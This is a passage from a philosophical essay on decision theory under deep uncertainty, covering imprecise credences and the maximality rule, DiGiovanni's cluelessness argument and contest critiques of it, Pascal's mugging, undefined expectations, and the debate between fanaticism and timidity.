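An agent with a credal set also needs a rule for making choices. Under the *maximality rule*, it prefers one option to another only if that option has a higher expected value under every function in the set. If it prefers neither, it may choose either. The agent can prefer one option even when the ranges of expected value overlap. The ticket on rain is worth from £40 to £70, and the same ticket with a £1 coin taped to it is worth from £41 to £71, but the agent prefers the second because it is worth £1 more under every function.

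### DiGiovanni's argument

The most ambitious recent use of this rule concerns people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises an argument he had made in a series of posts in 2025. It has three premises:

- To justify preferring one action to another on these grounds, an agent needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of itself, which could add up all the consequences, would give that action the higher expected value.
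- If the agent's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, it has no such reason in either direction, and the actions are incomparable.
- People's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

He concludes that concern for the total good gives no one a reason to choose one action over another. He doesn't recommend doing nothing, because that also has unknown consequences. Other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still apply and can settle the choice.

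The calculation behind the argument has five steps:

1. List the hypotheses the agent has thought of, each of which covers many possible futures, and add a catch-all.
2. Describe several more specific versions of each hypothesis.
3. Give each version a value, and form a set of probability distributions over the versions for each action.
4. Work out the action's expected value under every distribution, which gives a set of expected values.
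5. Prefer one action to another only if it does better under every distribution.

Steps 2 and 3 are needed because the value of a broad hypothesis depends on how likely each of its versions is. If some versions are worth 2.0 and others 0.2, the hypothesis is worth about 2.0 when nearly all the probability is on the better versions and about 0.2 when nearly all of it is on the worse ones.

DiGiovanni applies this to an AI safety intervention that changes the probabilities of four broad outcomes, which can be labelled A to D. One of his sets of guesses gives the following sum:

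| Outcome | Change in probability | Value | Change × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| B | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| C | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| D | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0.0000 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 |

The intervention therefore seems worthwhile. If B is worth 0.2 and everything else stays the same, the sum becomes

−0.0140 + 0.0020 − 0.0002 + 0.0000 = −0.0122,

and the intervention does harm. The result changes sign when B is worth 1.42. DiGiovanni's range for B runs from 0.2 to 2.0, so the maximality rule gives no preference between the intervention and inaction. In another pair of examples, he leaves the values alone and moves 0.01 of probability from D to A, which changes the total from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

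These sums show that the answer depends on the guesses, but not that the ranges have to be so wide. Someone who kept the other figures but could defend a range of 1.5 to 2.0 for B would have a clear case for the intervention. DiGiovanni has two main reasons for thinking that nobody can narrow the ranges enough.

Dividing a broad hypothesis into smaller ones soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future produce 1,024 combinations, and each combination still covers futures that differ greatly in value. It is also hard to assign a probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that covers every possibility nobody has found yet. People tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the ones they have found may be a biased sample, and nobody knows the overall direction of the bias. It is unclear how much finding a new way for a plan to go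 wrong should change someone's view of the possibilities they still haven't found.

A natural objection is that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. DiGiovanni admits that the ends are arbitrary but thinks a single number adds a further arbitrary choice. He seems right as long as the verdict doesn't depend on exactly where the ends are. But if B's range began at 1.41 instead of 1.43, the agent would stop preferring the intervention because of a difference nobody could justify.

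### Acting on a best guess

In 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum published several entries from a competition for critiques of the argument. One entrant would keep acting as if credences were precise, even when nobody can write them down. The entrant points out that everyone is unaware of some possibilities, yet people are right to eat a sandwich without working out the probability that it will kill them in a way they have never imagined. People can also have good reasons that they can't state, as when mathematicians sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. Finally, the entrant thinks that forecasting gets gradually harder from dice to politics to the distant future, with no point at which best guesses stop being useful.

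DiGiovanni answers that there is a principled place to stop, because two actions become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. People know roughly how sandwiches affect them and have eaten many safely, so any reasonable way of filling in the details favours eating one. Attempts to improve the distant future have a much worse record. In an example he takes from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, someone in the Middle Ages with this aim might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of promoting science.

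The entrant is probably right that no sharp line separates predicting politics from predicting the distant future, but DiGiovanni doesn't need one, since ranges of probability can widen gradually until they no longer support a choice. The comparison with mathematicians is also imperfect, because they can learn how far to trust their hunches from later proofs, while nobody has ever checked a guess about the total consequences of an action.

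The entrant also argues that effects nobody has thought of cancel out on average. If Alice has two hidden piles of heavy objects and asks which weighs more, it seems reasonable to give both the same expected weight. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of these effects doesn't imply that they cancel, and that discovering one new effect should change an agent's view of the rest, so that the rest no longer cancel on average.

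Alice's piles are a special case. Swapping the words "left" and "right" would barely change the question, so symmetry supports a credence of 1/2 about the piles. But training doctors and building roads differ in many known ways, so symmetry doesn't justify assuming that their unknown effects are equal.

### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

Another entrant treats unawareness as a lack of computation. People often have all the relevant facts but haven't yet combined them. For example, someone may know that people who give up beef eat more chicken, and that producing the same amount of meat takes many more chickens than cows, without noticing that a campaign against beef could increase the number of animals killed.

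Let *v* be the agent's current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let *R* be the variance of the estimate it would reach after unlimited thought. If the agent can't predict which way further thought will move its estimate, the average end point is *v*. A standard result called Cantelli's inequality then limits the probability that the agent would change its mind about which action is better:

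P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + *v*²/*R*).

If *R* is 1, the probability is at most 0.2 when *v* is 2 and at most 0.1 when *v* is 3. The entrant thinks an agent can estimate *R* from how much its recent thinking has changed the estimate, because people usually think of the largest considerations first. The chess program Stockfish similarly searches for longer when its choice of move keeps changing.

This is a good account of some unawareness, but a chess program starts with the complete rules and can see the whole board. The physician of 1348 could have thought indefinitely about bad air and planets without arriving at the idea of bacteria. The entrant accepts that the method doesn't supply missing facts and may produce a bad guess. *R* may also be as hard to specify as the original credence. If *v* is 2 and *R* could be anything from 1 to 100, the limit on the probability of a reversal ranges from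 0.2 to 0.96.

DiGiovanni discusses a related objection, that precise expected value can still be the right ideal despite people's limitations. He answers that a standard of rationality has to fit the agent's actual situation, in which there is no well-defined number to aim at.

### Degrees of justification

Another entrant accepts ranges but rejects the maximality rule, because any single function in the set can prevent a preference. Suppose an action's expected value ranges from −0.01 to 1,000,000, and doing nothing has a value of 0. Maximality gives no preference, however high the upper end is. If slight evidence then raises the lower end to 0.01, the rule switches to a full preference for acting.

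The entrant suggests that an action can be better to some degree. When the range includes 0, one simple measure is

(lower end + upper end) / (upper end − lower end).

The measure runs from −1, when doing nothing is clearly better, to 1, when acting is clearly better. A range from −1 to 100 gives 99/101, or about 0.98. If the intervention's two totals, −0.0122 and +0.0058, were the ends of its range, the measure would be about −0.36, which counts against intervening. But DiGiovanni chose those totals as illustrations, and if the upper end were +0.0130, the measure would be about +0.03. In a comment on the entry, DiGiovanni wrote that when comparing total consequences, he saw no reason to think either end of the range was further from zero than the other.

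To compare two uncertain actions, the entrant considers ranking them by the midpoints of their ranges. Another commenter pointed out that this can reverse a ranking because of something the choice doesn't affect. Suppose a credal set has four functions, and a town can build a bridge or a tunnel:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
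| Tunnel | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Weather | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Bridge + weather | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Tunnel + weather | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The midpoint rule favours the bridge, but it switches to the tunnel if the town includes the weather, which will be the same either way. The entrant replies that this may be acceptable when people are judging total outcomes, and offers the rule only as an example of a graded approach. Still, the reversal is a serious defect in a rule for choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. The complaint about vetoes is more convincing than the proposed replacement, because it is hard to believe that one barely admissible function should cancel a large advantage under all the others.

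### Which consequences an impartial agent must count

Another entry rejects the first of DiGiovanni's three premises, the normative one, as unsupported. The premise assumes that an impartial comparison has to cover every possible consequence, but "impartial" has other established meanings that don't require anyone to consider the whole future. A judge is impartial if she is competent, diligent and free of bias. A rule for sharing out benefits is impartial if it makes no difference which person gets which share.

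DiGiovanni says he feels "relatively confused" about this premise and would welcome better criticism of it. He does reply to the related suggestion that people can rely on rules of thumb, arguing that a rule of thumb justifies an action on impartial grounds only if there is some reason to think it tracks the action's total consequences.

The entry shows that a person can be fair without counting everything, but this doesn't help someone who wants the best total outcome. An unbiased judge who has seen a tenth of the evidence may still have no idea who is guilty. People who reject the premise can avoid DiGiovanni's conclusion by setting aside the effects they can't assess. As he notes, they should then arguably prioritize near-term problems.

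### Simulated agents

*The Learning Trap* (2026), another entry, uses simulations to test how agents that use ranges of probability perform. According to its authorship note, Claude Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code, and the person who submitted it reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, an agent makes 500 choices among ten projects of unknown value and a safe option worth 0. About half the projects are harmful. Each time the agent chooses a project, it gets a noisy report of the project's value. The simulation ran 300 times with four kinds of agent:

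- An agent with precise credences earned about 661 on average.
- An agent with a range of credences, which picked at random among the options that maximality allowed, earned about 670, a difference well within chance.
- An agent with the same range, which took the safe option unless a project looked good even in the worst case, earned exactly 0.
- An agent that picked projects at random earned about 0.

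The cautious agent never tried a project, so it never got a report that could narrow its range. The agent that picked freely started with 11 allowed options and had fewer than two left, on average, by step 100. Keynes's advice to decide on a whim works well here because each choice brings information.

The second simulation has one choice between two actions with equal and opposite values, and no feedback. Over 200,000 trials, an agent that acted on a best guess earned an average of 0.001, the same as one that flipped a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases. But the result follows from the program's assumption that the best guess is independent of the truth. Someone who thinks best guesses are slightly better than chance would reject that assumption.

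The third model compares policies. A familiar activity earns 1 per step. An unfamiliar one earns 2 per step if conditions are favourable. Otherwise, the agent loses 50 once and goes back to the familiar activity. A single try reveals whether conditions are favourable. With 10 steps left, trying the unfamiliar activity is worthwhile only if the probability of favourable conditions is above 0.84. With 500 steps left, the threshold falls to 0.09.

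Suppose the agent's probability ranges from 0.15 to 0.9 and it has 500 steps. Even at 0.15, trying the unfamiliar activity gains about 0.15 × 500 = 75 and loses about 0.85 × 50 = 43. So under the maximality rule, the agent should try it. The essay argues that people who can't compare single actions may still be able to compare policies of this kind.

DiGiovanni replied in a comment that he had never recommended the safe option as a default, and that people can choose for other reasons. He added that learning about some new considerations is much easier than learning about all those that determine whether an action does more good than harm, and that people don't know how many steps they have. The essay's figures support this last point. With 250 steps the threshold is 0.17, so an agent whose range starts at 0.15 no longer has a verdict. The simulations make a good case against treating suspended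 judgement as a reason to stand still, but they apply only where acting reveals what the agent needs to know.

### Turning down a sure gain

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that ranges can lead an agent to pass up free money. Someone offers the agent two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other, and tells it about both in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
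- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

Taking both bets guarantees $5. If *p* is the probability of H, the expected value is 15 − 25*p* for bet A and 25*p* − 10 for bet B. Bet A is worth taking when *p* is below 0.6 and bet B when *p* is above 0.4, so an agent with a single credence will always take at least one.

Suppose instead that the agent's credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Neither is positive across the whole range, so the agent may refuse A and then refuse B, even though accepting both would have guaranteed $5. Elga thinks a rational agent would never refuse both, whatever it believes about H.

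One reply is that the agent should choose a plan for both bets together. Taking both is worth $5 more than refusing both under every probability function, so maximality rules out refusing both. An agent that has refused A can remember this and take B.

Defenders of Elga's view can object that the past shouldn't matter. Once A is gone, the agent faces the same choice about B as someone who was never offered A, and it seems odd that one must take B while the other may refuse. This objection relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. DiGiovanni rejects the principle in his reply to a similar argument, in which a series of trades drains an agent's money. He finds the principle much less plausible than his own first premise.

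The reply seems good enough for bets that the agent knows are coming. People carry out plans all the time, and this agent can stick to its plan and take B without going against its preferences. Elga's argument still shows that the maximality rule is incomplete if an agent applies it to one choice at a time.

### Searching with a range

Suppose the agent's probability of securing outcome X, worth 1,000,000, ranges from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. The search is then worth between 1 and 100, and the task is worth 10, so under maximality the agent may do either. This would still be true if the task were worth 12.

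Someone who prefers best guesses might tell the agent to use the middle of the range, but there are two natural ways to find it. The average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 20,000, which makes the search worth about 50. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is 1 in 100,000, which makes the search worth 10, the same as the task. Without a reason to favour one method, the agent can't say whether the search is five times as good as the task or equal to it.

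A person in this position could consider other things, such as a promise to do the task. An agent with only a utility function can't, so it does whatever its designers made it do when options are incomparable.

The agent may still be able to learn more before choosing. Suppose a short trial lowers the payoff by 0.5 and reveals for certain whether the search would succeed. The agent then searches if it would and does the task otherwise. Compared with doing the task straight away, the trial gains about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the lowest probability and about 99.5 at the highest. It also beats searching straight away, because the agent can still do the task if the search would fail. The trial is therefore the best option under every function, so the agent can choose it without settling on a single credence.

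An agent that knows almost nothing about X couldn't learn from evidence if it started with a range that includes every number between 0 and 1, though it might want such a range. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if X exists than if it doesn't raises a credence of 0.5 to about 0.99, but it also raises 1/101 to 0.5 and 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Every number between 0 and 1 can be reached from some starting credence in this way, so the range doesn't change. To learn, the agent has to leave out the extremes, and it needs to know something about X to justify doing so.

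A range of probabilities doesn't help if "X" means nothing, because each probability function in the set must still assign a probability to some event. Keynes's walker could suspend judgement about whether it would rain because he knew what getting wet would be like.

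## Whether a tiny probability of a vast value should decide the choice

Suppose the informant explains what X is, and the agent arrives at a credence of 0.003 that a search would secure it. Searching then has a higher expected value than the task worth 10 if X is worth more than 10/0.003, or about 3,333. If the credence were a billion times smaller, X would have to be worth a billion times more, about 3.3 trillion. Under the expected-value rule, any credence above zero can decide the choice if the prize is large enough. Some philosophers accept this. Others think the rule needs changing, but every change they have suggested has odd consequences of its own.

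### Pascal's wager

Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think God's existence unlikely. In the simplest version, a believer gains an infinitely good afterlife if God exists and loses some worldly pleasures if not. If *p* is the probability that God exists, believing has an expected value of

*p* × ∞ − (1 − *p*) × (a finite loss) = ∞

for any *p* above 0, and not believing has only a finite expected value. Lučiūnas's argument has the same form, with outcome X in place of heaven.

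An infinite value multiplied by any positive probability, however small, is still infinite. Someone who tosses a coin and becomes religious only if it lands heads therefore has the same infinite expected value as someone who becomes religious straight away. So does someone who ignores the question but might convert later. Similarly, an agent that does its task might stumble on X, so doing the task also has infinite expected value, and maximizing expected value gives the agent no reason to search for X instead.

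*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how to avoid this result by comparing options case by case. Suppose the search has a 2% chance of leading to X, the task has a 1% chance of leading to X and is otherwise worth 10, and the search would lead to X whenever the task would. In the 1% of cases where both lead to X, the options tie. In the other 99%, the search has about a 1% chance of X and the task yields 10 for certain. An agent that prefers any chance of an infinite good to any certain finite good will prefer the search in those cases, so it should prefer the search overall. Lučiūnas's conclusion then still holds, but it depends on the agent already having this preference and no longer follows from multiplying by infinity.

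If the search might also lead to something infinitely bad, its expected value is ∞ − ∞. This is undefined because two quantities that grow without limit can differ by any amount. For example, as *n* grows, 2*n* − *n* also grows without limit, while (*n* + 5) − *n* is always 5.

Rival possibilities matter even when every value is finite. Suppose the search has a probability *p* of leading to X, worth 1,000,000, and a probability *q* of leading to an outcome worth −1,000,000. Its expected value is (*p* − *q*) × 1,000,000. If *p* is 0.003 and *q* is 0.002, this is 1,000, and if *q* is 0.004, it is −1,000. An agent that knows almost nothing about X has little idea whether *p* or *q* is larger.

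### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky thinks the possibility of rival gods defeats Pascal's original wager. For every god who rewards belief, we can imagine another who admits only atheists to heaven, and since all the stakes are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel out. *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes a case with finite stakes that is harder to dismiss. A stranger says, in effect, "Give me five dollars, or I'll use magic powers from outside this simulated world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people."

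The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion 3s high. 3^^^^3 is far larger.

The stranger's story is extremely unlikely, but a sensible agent might not assign it a probability low enough to offset the stakes. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, roughly halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so raising the stakes to that number lowers the hypothesis's probability only slightly. Yudkowsky imagines a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by even this fraction still gives a vast number.

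Yudkowsky would rather doubt his understanding of rationality than hand over the money. But he worried that an AI built to calculate such probabilities would have no similar instinct to refuse, and he offered no solution.

A commenter on the post objected that paying is as likely to kill those people as to save them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that they don't quite cancel, because people keep their word more often than chance. A third thought that this record is useless here, because the stranger is either telling the truth, and so isn't an ordinary person, or telling an outrageous lie to make money. This is a good reason to give his threat very little weight, but it doesn't make the two probabilities exactly equal, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, the slightest difference decides the choice.

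Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with 10 times its contents. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal answers that such a large repayment is much less likely. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is

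1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake is to name a probability before he knows how much is promised. His earlier answer was better, because he lowered the probability as the offer rose. But to be safe from every offer, he has to lower it at least as fast as the offer grows. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, if *N* lives are claimed to be at stake and the agent's credence is only 1/√*N*, the expected number of lives is still √*N*, which is vast when *N* is vast.

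Later versions of the mugger's argument are more plausible. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub who wants a pint appeals to realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect humanity's long-term future.

### Games without an expected value

Some gambles have no expected value even though every payoff is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the best-known game related to these, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2^*n* if this happens on toss *n*. Each possible result adds (1/2^*n*) × 2^*n* = 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite.

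In *Vexing expectations* (2004), Harris Nover and Alan Hájek changed the payoffs so that wins alternate with losses. In their "Pasadena game", the payoff for heads on toss *n* is (−1)^(*n*−1) × 2^*n*/*n*:

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

In this order, the last column adds up to 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2, or about 0.69. If the order is instead one win, then two losses, and so on, the same terms add up to about 0.35. The terms can be ordered to reach any total, including plus or minus infinity. The game is the same however the results are listed, so Nover and Hájek conclude that it has no expected value, and that decision theory offers no guidance when people need it.

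*Putting Expectations in Order* disagrees with this diagnosis. It holds that decision theory gives several conflicting answers, and that it is right to be sensitive to order. Easwaran suggested in 2008 that the game is worth ln 2, the value its average payoff tends towards over many plays. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander 2011) uses a modified version of the game to argue that this value can be a very poor guide to a single play. The objection matters for outcome X because the agent will probably search for it only once.

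A small chance of the Pasadena game is enough to spoil an ordinary choice. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one in a billion chance that doing its task will somehow commit it to playing. The task's expected value is then

(0.999999999 × 10) + (0.000000001 × undefined),

which is undefined. Regularity spreads this problem to every option, as Hájek argued.

The agent can still make some choices. If two options carry the same chance of the game, on the same tosses, it can set the game aside and compare the options on everything else. This is how a person chooses lunch without first evaluating every possible gamble. The method doesn't help if the options carry different chances of the game, or chances that the agent can't compare.

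### The empty column

Lučiūnas's decision table in *God vs AI scientifically* has the same defect, because it contains NULL, the empty-set symbol, for the case where no "fundamental ought" exists. If the fundamental ought has a probability of 0.003 and seeking it would then be worth *v*, seeking has an expected value of

0.003*v* + (0.997 × NULL).

As the commenters pointed out, neither action then has an expected value.

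One possible repair is to ignore the NULL column and choose by the other one. Philosophers have debated a similar move for nihilism, the view that nothing matters. Jacob Ross argued in 2006 that an agent can ignore theories on which nothing matters when deciding what to do. This is attractive because, if nothing matters, acting as if something did does no harm. William MacAskill argued in 2013 that nihilism instead undermines the calculation.

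The disagreement is about whether nihilism gives actions a value of zero or no value at all (NULL). If it gives every action a value of 0, its column adds nothing to either sum, and the other column determines the choice. If it gives actions no value, then even a one-in-a-billion credence in nihilism leaves every expected value undefined. An agent can avoid this by dropping the column, but it is then no longer following the expected-value rule, and it needs some account of which columns it may drop. Dropping every undefined case would be far too permissive, because the agent would then accept $1 in return for a 99% chance of having to play the Pasadena game.

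Even if Ross is right about nihilism, his argument doesn't help Lučiūnas, because a cup-making agent's given goal still matters in the NULL column. The column should contain the values this goal assigns, for example 10 for doing the task and 0 for seeking the fundamental ought. If the task is worth nothing when a fundamental ought exists, its expected value is 0.997 × 10 = 9.97, and seeking is better only if *v* exceeds about 3,323.

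This table gives an answer only because *v* and the 10 are on one scale. One commenter noted that the two columns need a common measure. Nobody has said how many cups a unit of fundamental ought is worth, so an agent could get either result by choosing the exchange rate.

### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc, one of the people with whom Yudkowsky had discussed the mugging in 2006, proved that an agent can run into undefined values without meeting a mugger. His theorem in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) has these conditions:

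- The agent's hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could produce and that fits the agent's observations so far. The agent gives each of them a positive probability.
- The probabilities don't shrink too fast. When the hypotheses are in a numbered list, some computable function that is always positive stays below them.
- The agent's utility depends on what it receives from the environment, and its size grows beyond any limit, at least as fast as some computable function that does the same.

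De Blanc proved that every action then has an undefined expected utility.

The proof relies on the fact that short programs can have extremely large outputs. The largest number produced by any program of a given length that eventually stops grows faster than any computable function as the length increases. Under the second condition, the probabilities shrink no faster than a computable function. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a large product of probability and utility, so the terms of the sum don't approach zero and the sum doesn't converge.

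The theorem is a serious problem for an agent that is open-minded in this particular way and has unbounded utility. It doesn't cover agents that care about things they can't perceive, or that give some computable environments no probability. A bounded utility function avoids the problem, since an average of numbers between two limits always exists.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty doesn't depend on infinite sums or on the expected-value rule. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, and then offers more swaps. Each swap multiplies the number of years by 10 and lowers the probability of getting them by 0.1%, so each seems a good trade. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that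 had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Any theory about the value of such gambles has to accept one of three things, which Beckstead and Thomas define as follows:

- **Timidity.** Sometimes a slight fall in the probability of a prize outweighs any increase in its size, however large.
- **Recklessness.** For any certain prize and any tiny probability, there is some finite prize that is better to have with that probability than the first prize is to have for certain.
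- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof works the same way as the story. If a theory isn't timid, each ticket can be swapped for a better one with a slightly lower probability of winning, and the swaps can continue until that probability is as low as anyone likes. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

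Under the expected-value rule, a theory is timid when the value of finite prizes has an upper limit and reckless when it doesn't. Anyone who wants to refuse the mugger and keep transitivity must therefore accept some timidity or find a reason to give his offers extremely low probabilities.

### A limit on value

The simplest form of timidity puts a ceiling on utility. If nothing can be worth more than 3,000 to the agent, a credence of 0.003 in X contributes at most 9 to expected utility, so the task worth 10 is better whatever the informant claims about X. For the same reason, the agent would refuse to give a mugger something worth 10 if it thought the mugger's story was less than 0.3% likely.

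A ceiling also affects choices with no tiny probabilities in them. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone for whom 10^10 extra years of happy life are already almost at the ceiling. The person has to choose between two bets on a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra years from the second bet are worth almost nothing to this person, so the extra second of misery can make them choose the first, which seems far too cautious.

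A ceiling on value can also favour long shots, even though a person might adopt one to keep unlikely possibilities from deciding their choices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report an equally happy past. An unlikely conspiracy theory holds that earlier generations hid terrible suffering. If the historians are right, the world is already close to the ceiling, and modestly helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It might therefore be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

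### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and Bradley Monton is among those who defend this approach today. It seems sensible but is hard to state as a rule. If someone picks a number at random between 0 and 1 and gives you that many years of happy life, every exact result has a probability of zero, and you can't ignore them all. Which results the rule ignores also depends on how finely you describe them. A 1/2 chance of "ten happy years" is well above any threshold, but those ten years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability small enough to ignore.

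Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version of the rule that an agent should ignore tiny probabilities. The agent arranges the possible results from worst to best and ignores those at the two ends, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, it ignores the best results if their combined probability is below that figure, and likewise the worst. But the agent will then prefer saving one life with a probability just above the threshold to saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it. It will also accept any gamble whose chance of winning is slightly above the threshold if the prize is big enough.

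Nicholas Smith gives a practical argument for ignoring small probabilities. Nobody can work out probabilities exactly, so the rules for choosing must allow a small margin of error. People may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so they should also be able to ignore outcomes whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let people ignore outcomes up to twice the original margin, then three times, and eventually all outcomes. This is a good objection to deriving a fixed threshold from the need for a margin of error, but it doesn't rule out choosing a threshold for convenience and admitting that it is rough.

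No sensible threshold would exclude X at 0.003. That is more likely than getting nine heads in a row with a fair coin, and people wear seat belts on short trips to guard against much less likely accidents. An agent that really has this credence, and knows that X is worth a million, has an ordinary reason to search. Lučiūnas needs the much stronger claim that the agent should search however small its credence is.

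### Probabilities that shrink with the stakes

Another response is to keep the expected-value rule but assign lower probabilities to stories with high stakes. Yudkowsky considered a penalty for hypotheses that require a great deal of computation. Simulating 3^^^^3 people takes more computation than simulating one, so the penalty would make the mugger's story unlikely enough to offset its stakes. But it would also wrongly favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

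In a comment on the same post, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a more selective rule, now known as the "leverage penalty". If a world contains *N* people whose lives depend on one person's choice, hardly anyone in it can be that person. An agent should therefore assign a probability of at most about 1/*N* to being in that position. The expected number of lives at stake is then at most about (1/*N*) × *N* = 1, however large a number the mugger names.

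This remedy is the most attractive because it gives a reason for the low probability. But according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky noted that the penalty may apply even to claims probable enough for a rational agent to take seriously. Suppose the mugger names 10^80 people and then performs a miracle that is 10^30 times likelier if he is telling the truth than if he isn't. The agent's credence rises only from 10^−80 to about 10^−50. If the mugger names a large enough number, no evidence he could show the agent would make his story likely.

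The penalty also works only for value that is spread over many people. If X is an extremely long and happy life for one person, there is no large group of people to make the agent's position unusual. Applying the penalty here would require extending the reasoning, perhaps by counting moments of life instead of people.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks these remedies are worse than the problem. He defends *fanaticism*, which is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one life, or on speculative research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the bednets but argues that the research is better.

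He gives little weight to the intuition because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. These results are good evidence that people underrate small risks, but they concern probabilities far higher than 1 in 10^100, so they don't show that people are wrong to ignore something that unlikely.

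Monton objects that expected value is a good guide over many repeated choices, but people live only once, and not long enough to expect to win a fanatical bet. Wilkinson replies that in ethics the success of the whole world matters, and countless people make choices that affect it. This reply works when the chance of winning is one in a million. In his own example, though, even if 10^24 people each made the bet, the chance of even one win would be only about 1 in 10^76. He suggests in a footnote that the world may contain infinitely many people making such choices, which would answer the objection but is a large assumption.

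Wilkinson's stronger arguments start from what someone must believe to reject fanaticism. He considers an agent who holds that a one in a billion chance of a prize is never better than a guaranteed 10, however large the prize, and asks how that agent treats smaller guaranteed amounts.

If the agent would give up a certain 1 for a one in a billion chance of some huge prize, it is inconsistent about scale, because it refuses to give up a certain 10 for the same chance of a prize ten times as large. If it would never give up any certain amount, however small, for such a chance, its preferences jump suddenly. Somewhere between certainty and one in a billion, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that the agent finds a trivial prize at the higher one at least as good as an astronomical prize at the lower one.

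Wilkinson also adapts an older objection about ancient Egypt. Suppose an agent counts the total value in history, but only up to 1,000, and can choose between a certain gain of 100 and a 1/2 chance of gaining 300. If the past contributed nothing, the gamble is worth 150 and the agent takes it. If the ancient Egyptians were so happy that the total already stands at 900, the gamble can add at most 100, so it is worth 50 and the agent takes the certain gain. The agent might therefore need to study Egyptology before deciding what to do today, though nothing it does will affect the Egyptians.

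These arguments are strong against someone who thinks, as Wilkinson assumes, that moral value is the total of value in all lives and that each additional life adds the same amount. Such a person would struggle to explain why the billionth life should count for less than the first. The arguments are weaker against an agent whose utility function has a limit. A machine that values only its first thousand cups isn't making a mistake about the value of cups. Its choices will be inconsistent across scales, but scale makes a difference to what it wants. Fanaticism may therefore be the right view of ethics without being a requirement of rationality for every agent.

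Fanaticism also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent should regard the St Petersburg game as better than any finite prize, even though every possible result of the game is a finite prize. Before two such games are played, a ticket for one is as good as a ticket for the other. But once the agent learns the result of one game, it would trade that prize for a ticket to the other, however large the prize was.

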